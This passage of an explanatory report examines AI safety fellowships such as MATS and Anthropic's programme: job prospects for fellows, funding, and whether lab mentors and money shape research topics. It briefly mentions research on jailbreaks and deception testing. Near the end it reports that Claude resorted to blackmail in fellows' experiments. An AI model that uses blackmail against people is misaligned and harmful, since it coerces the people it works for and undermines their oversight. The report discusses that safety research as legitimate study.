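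Both programmes are small compared with the imbalance they are meant to correct. About seven fellowships train around 300 people a year for non-research work, while the research fellowships train over 2,000. But a nonprofit that finally finds a good head of operations may be able to hire several researchers, so 20 well-chosen managers could matter more than 20 additional researchers.

New organisations also need funders with time to assess them. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, and some say they pass up good opportunities for lack of time. If Anthropic goes public, employees who sell shares may donate much more to the field, so the lab that hired many of the fellows could indirectly pay for posts outside it. But more money won't create many posts until there are people to assess the proposals and others to manage the work.

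### Follow-on grants

The simplest way to keep fellows in the independent field is to keep paying them. According to Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, about 70% of its recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months, a slightly smaller share than at MATS.

These extensions add up to a lot of research. If 75 of 100 MATS fellows stay for an average of nine months, they do about 56 years of work, as much as a nonprofit with 56 researchers does in a year. Almost no nonprofit in the independent field is that large. The extensions also give employers the longer trial period that MATS's interviewees wanted.

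But when an extension ends, the next cohort is also approaching the job market. MATS has added an autumn cohort, which takes it from two cohorts a year to three, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. If the number of permanent posts doesn't grow, a longer extension only delays each fellow's competition for one. The delay can still be worthwhile if the fellow learns to work with little supervision in that time.

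Kidd's appeal also mentions plans for a residency of one to two years, which is closer to a junior research post than to a fellowship. Someone who stays for two years might then be able to supervise others, which would help with the shortage of senior people in a way that another 12-week cohort can't. MATS would also be acting as an employer and would have to raise money for the residents each year.

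### Moves out of the labs

Experienced people sometimes leave labs for organizations outside them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both brought knowledge of how labs work and have since helped create jobs for others.

Neither joined a lab through the fellowships described here, which didn't exist at the time. Programmes publicise many alumni who joined a lab, but hardly any who later left one for a nonprofit or a government. Most alumni have been in their jobs for only a year or two, so this may change. A fellow who spends five years at Anthropic and then starts a nonprofit would be the kind of senior researcher the field lacks, even though a survey in her second year would have counted her as a loss.

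### Automation and outside evaluators

AI systems can now do some of the work that organisations used to give to junior researchers, such as writing code for experiments. In the MATS interviews, some teams at frontier labs said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code that somebody later had to rewrite.

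Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with good judgement about what to study. Most of the technical organisations mainly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of research at the time, but thought that people who can start a new one would become more valuable within two years. MATS fellows usually work within a mentor's research agenda, so many of them are training for a kind of job that employers expect to become less common.

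AI tools could also help newcomers. A fellow who can run ten experiments in the time that one used to take gets more practice at judging results, and may need less of a supervisor's time. It isn't clear from MATS's interviews which effect will be larger, and AI tools have improved considerably since late 2025. If organisations stop hiring juniors, they will save money for a few years, but nobody will have trained the next group of senior researchers. Policy work is probably less exposed to AI, since much of it is persuading people and earning their trust.

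Outside evaluation could create new posts. If each of the four organisations that supply OpenAI's embedded assessors assigned five people to the work, that would make 20 posts, and similar arrangements at two more labs would bring the total to 60. Sixty posts would be few for 2,000 graduates, but a large addition to the roughly 200 research posts a year that nonprofits, public bodies and universities have been advertising.

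A legal duty to commission outside audits would give evaluators steadier work than a lab's promise, which the lab can withdraw. An organisation that expects to audit every major model for ten years can hire and train permanent staff. One with a single contract that may not be renewed will probably move existing researchers from other projects, so the number of posts will hardly change.

The first evaluators will also need experience. They must know where to look in a lab's systems and be able to argue with its engineers, and the people best prepared for that have worked at a lab. At first, auditing jobs may therefore go more to senior staff leaving the labs than to recent fellows. Once those senior people have settled in, they could supervise the juniors nobody has had time for.

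## Do lab mentors and lab money decide what outside researchers study?

Even if every fellow found a job outside the labs, they could all still be working on questions the labs had picked. Labs can influence topics by publishing priority areas, choosing projects through their mentors, and controlling access to models and computing. Fellows may also favor topics that interest the labs because they want a job there later.

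### Priority areas

Anthropic invites fellows to work on "some of Anthropic's highest priority AI safety research questions". Since August 2025, its postings have asked for projects "aligned with our research priorities", though much else in them has changed. In the posting for its 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said the programme aimed to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent. In a later version, which appears in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, the purpose is to foster "AI research and engineering talent", with no mention of safety. Most postings also require an empirical project. The economics and policy posting on h.careers omits the word "empirical" but still requires projects that fit Anthropic's priorities.

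Anthropic gave applicants to the pilot 18 examples of the research it had in mind, from jailbreaking models to testing whether a model can report on its own internal states. Ten of them came from earlier collaborations between its mentors and outsiders.

OpenAI leaves more room for other topics, since its list of priority areas ends with "among others". But it is especially interested in "empirically grounded" work, so a mathematician who wants to prove theorems about future systems would struggle to fit either fellowship. She would have done better to apply to the Alignment Project, the pooled fund in which labs are not the only ones choosing what to support.

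### The mentor's project

Anthropic fellows normally choose among their mentors' proposals. A fellow can presumably suggest her own idea, but she needs an Anthropic researcher willing to supervise it.

MATS told applicants to its eighth cohort that mentors "vary considerably" in how much they influence project choices. One governance stream in MATS's *Policy and Governance* suggests projects on verifying AI treaties or tracking job losses caused by AI, but also lets fellows propose their own. MATS has also accepted applications based on a person's own research proposal, though it warned that this route would probably be more selective than applying under a mentor. GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, gives its fellows more freedom. According to its *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025), they carry out a project "of their choice".

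A popular mentor can also influence people he doesn't take on. In summer 2025, Nanda helped eight to ten people who had completed only his training phase turn their short projects into papers. They had applied to an interpretability researcher, so most presumably wanted to do interpretability anyway.

Newcomers often benefit from being given a project, because they can't yet tell which questions they could answer in three months. Doctoral supervisors also give their students projects. The practice becomes a concern for the field only if many of the mentors work for a few companies, as nearly all do in Anthropic's fellowship and at least a fifth do in MATS.

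### Models, computing and conversation

A researcher who depends on a lab's models can only study what her access allows, so API credits steer her towards studying how released models behave. An Anthropic fellow can also spend about $60,000 on computing in four months. This favours experiments, because the budget greatly helps someone testing 16 models but hardly helps a theorist.

Researchers at universities can apply for access without joining a fellowship. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten public programmes that give researchers access to advanced AI, six of them run by OpenAI or Anthropic. Six of the ten did not state how long access would last. This favours short projects, because a doctoral student can hardly plan a three-year study of a model if she may lose access after six months.

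In eight or nine of the ten, the public terms didn't show a clear way for researchers to start the intended work without further action by their institutions. This result is fairly uncertain, because Lavinda had AI models code the documents twice and the two rounds often disagreed on this point. She also tried to use a 25-seat workspace that a provider had awarded her. She asked her university whether its rules allowed this, and 18 days later had received only an automated ticket. The university caused that delay, so obstacles to access don't always come from the labs. Her study did not look at whether access changes what people choose to study.

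Access to people also matters. Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that people who work in shared offices such as Constellation hear a lot that nobody publishes. He said one reason is that some people can't say publicly what they believe about AI safety because it would look bad. A fellow in Berkeley therefore learns which problems insiders take seriously, which researchers elsewhere may not know.

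But independent researchers can influence the labs in the same way. Sam Marks, who works at Anthropic and mentors its fellows, says on Constellation's website that talking to safety researchers there was "an essential part" of how he decided which research to prioritise. Some ideas that fellows get from lab mentors may therefore have started at a nonprofit.

### The next job

A fellow who hopes for an extension or a job at the lab needs to satisfy their mentor. At the stipend Anthropic advertised in August 2025, a four-month extension was worth about $36,000. MATS says its fellows can get an extension only with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement.

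Fellows have good reason to choose a project that their mentor likes and that they can finish quickly. They also need papers. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of fellows told MATS that their publication record was an obstacle to a career in alignment. Fellows in that position may well avoid slow theoretical questions, or ones that would annoy a future employer, even if nobody asks them to.

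There is no public evidence that a fellow has dropped a topic for this reason. It would be hard to find, because people rarely announce the projects they decided not to propose. MATS and Anthropic could ask former fellows about it in an anonymous survey.

### Who can hold back a paper

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published rules on whether it reviews a fellow's draft, who owns the code and data, or what the fellow must keep confidential. The fellows' contracts presumably cover all of this. Anthropic wants the work to be public, and over 65% of its fellows have published. Most of the others probably haven't finished or didn't get good enough results, but an outsider couldn't tell if Anthropic had asked one of them to hold a paper back.

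Some review before publication is sensible. Anthropic's fellows found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in blockchain contracts, and publishing the details before anyone could fix them might have helped thieves. A lab could reserve the right to delay a paper for a month and remove dangerous details, while promising not to change its conclusions. If Anthropic or OpenAI already has such a rule, the lab would lose nothing by publishing it.

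MATS doesn't seem to have public rules on these points either. Its fellows do independent research on private grants, so they have no employer who could claim the results. But if a fellow writes a paper with a mentor from Google DeepMind, the mentor probably needs the lab's approval to be listed as an author. The lab would then have some say over publication, even though MATS hasn't given it any.

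### What fellows have studied

The obvious test is to sort every paper from one Anthropic cohort and one MATS cohort by topic and by the mentor's employer. Anthropic doesn't seem to list papers by cohort, so for now we can only roughly compare the projects it has chosen to describe with the topic shares MATS has reported for two cohorts.

| Sample | Size | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's examples for the pilot | 18 projects | Robustness and control 6, model organisms 5, AI welfare 3, scalable oversight 2, interpretability 2 |
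| Fellows' work that Anthropic described in autumn 2026 | 5 projects | Security 2, model organisms 2, interpretability 1 |
| MATS, summer 2023 | 60 fellows, 15 mentors | Evaluations and demonstrations of capabilities about a third, mechanistic interpretability about a fifth, the rest spread over other areas |
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | Fellows' presentations | 52% featured interpretability |

Both programmes do a lot of interpretability and behavioural testing of models. According to MATS's *Summer 2023*, that cohort also worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to pursue goals, and on how AI systems might cooperate. The Anthropic samples include no work on these two subjects or on governance, though Anthropic has since added its economics and policy track. Neither programme has a named category for research that criticises the labs, but some may exist under other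 headings, such as governance.

This comparison is weak evidence. At least 130 of Anthropic's fellows may have published, but Anthropic described only five projects, presumably ones it was proud of. The MATS cohorts also predate Anthropic's fellowship. The share of interpretability at MATS appears to have jumped from a fifth to a half between one cohort and the next. That may only mean that MATS counted differently, since a presentation can feature interpretability without being mainly about it.

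The mentors' employers are even harder to compare, because Anthropic has named mentors for only three of the five projects and MATS doesn't break its topic shares down by mentor. The mentors Anthropic has named include one prominent outsider, Owain Evans of the nonprofit Truthful AI, who helped supervise the work on subliminal learning.

A better comparison would be between MATS fellows with lab mentors and MATS fellows with nonprofit mentors, to see whether they study different things. Someone could try this with the summer 2025 cohort of 98 fellows, whose projects MATS has published. But people who enjoy theory will apply to work with theorists, so a difference in topics wouldn't show that the mentors had changed what fellows wanted to study.

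### Evidence from AI research at large

The evidence is better for AI research in general. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) compared the topics of AI preprints from universities and companies. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics and influenced other work more. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing, and did less work on the social and ethical effects of AI.

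*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that 22% of papers at leading conferences had an industry co-author in 2000, rising to 38% in 2020. Industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021.

The labs' preference for experiments on large models fits this pattern. But these figures show only where companies are involved, not whether companies changed what people study or hired people who already studied it. Safety research also differs from the rest of AI because many independent researchers chose topics such as interpretability for their own reasons.

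*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) looked more directly at the effect of money by examining how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered funding for particular subjects. It took a great deal of money to get a scientist to change direction even slightly. If AI researchers are similar, a $200,000 grant won't move an established professor far from the research she already wanted to do. A fellowship probably has much more effect on what a former software engineer studies, because he has no research direction to give up.

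Labs are also not the largest funders of training. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal writes that her team at Coefficient Giving gave away over $150 million in 2025. At 2026 rates, all 200 of Anthropic's fellows would have cost about $25 million in stipends and computing, spread over nearly two years. Much of the $150 million went to things other than research, such as university groups and events. Still, if money determines topics, philanthropists' funding deserves at least as much scrutiny as the labs' funding.

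### MATS and its main funder

Kidd told Haimes that from the beginning he tried to work out how Coefficient Giving decided what to fund, and then to build a better version of that process. MATS drew its mentor selection committee from the experts the funder would have consulted. Haimes called this a "red flag or orange flag" because MATS seemed to choose mentors according to where its money came from.

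Kidd disagreed. He accepted that early on Coefficient Giving had discussed with MATS which kinds of research it wanted to support. But he said that for at least two and a half years MATS had chosen mentors without consulting it, and that the funder now trusts MATS to pass its money on. Other funders, such as Longview Philanthropy, have been choosier about topics, partly because they look for gaps Coefficient Giving has left.

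Kidd also described a recent selection in which about 30 advisers reviewed 275 mentor applicants. MATS accepted the top 10% and rejected the bottom 40%, and its own staff decided on the rest. It turned down roughly 80% overall, so staff chose about half of the 55 or so mentors it accepted. MATS gave extra weight to neglected research agendas when filling those places. Kidd compared this to making perhaps 20 long-shot bets that together form a large part of the programme.

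This is a safeguard against everyone studying the same thing, but it doesn't fully answer Haimes. If MATS asks the same experts as its funder, it can decide quite freely and still reach conclusions similar to the funder's. The advisers' lower ratings for governance proposals offer a simpler explanation than lab pressure for why governance is a small part of MATS.

### Is the labs' influence a bad thing?

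Lab mentors see which defences fail in practice because their companies train models and sell them to millions of users. A student without such a mentor may spend a year on a problem that the labs solved long ago. Labs are also more likely to use the results of research they mentor. A doctoral student elsewhere would have had much more trouble getting Anthropic to adopt the jailbreak defence that one of its fellows developed.

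Having a lab mentor also doesn't prevent embarrassing results. Anthropic's own Claude was among the models that resorted to blackmail in the fellows' experiments. The work on subliminal learning raised doubts about a common way of training models. Hobbhahn says his MATS mentor, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, was supportive when Hobbhahn was starting Apollo, which now tests frontier models for deception.

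A critic could still object that publishing a flaw in a model is different from asking whether the company should have built it. Anthropic can use a paper on blackmail to train its next model to behave better, which improves its product. A paper arguing that all labs should stop because none can yet make the next generation of models safe gives Anthropic nothing to fix. The company could allow such a project, but it doesn't ask for one in its list of research areas.

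How much this matters depends partly on whether the labs have chosen the right problems. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the methods they favour will still work on much more capable systems. If nearly all newcomers learn those methods, there is a 30% chance that most of them will have to start again just when the field needs them most. So training some people in other approaches is worthwhile even if the labs are probably right.

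Money alone may not produce that variety. Kidd told Haimes that other funders find it very hard to identify good projects that Coefficient Giving hasn't already funded. If so, a donor who wants research that questions the labs may first have to find people who want to do it and mentors who can supervise them.
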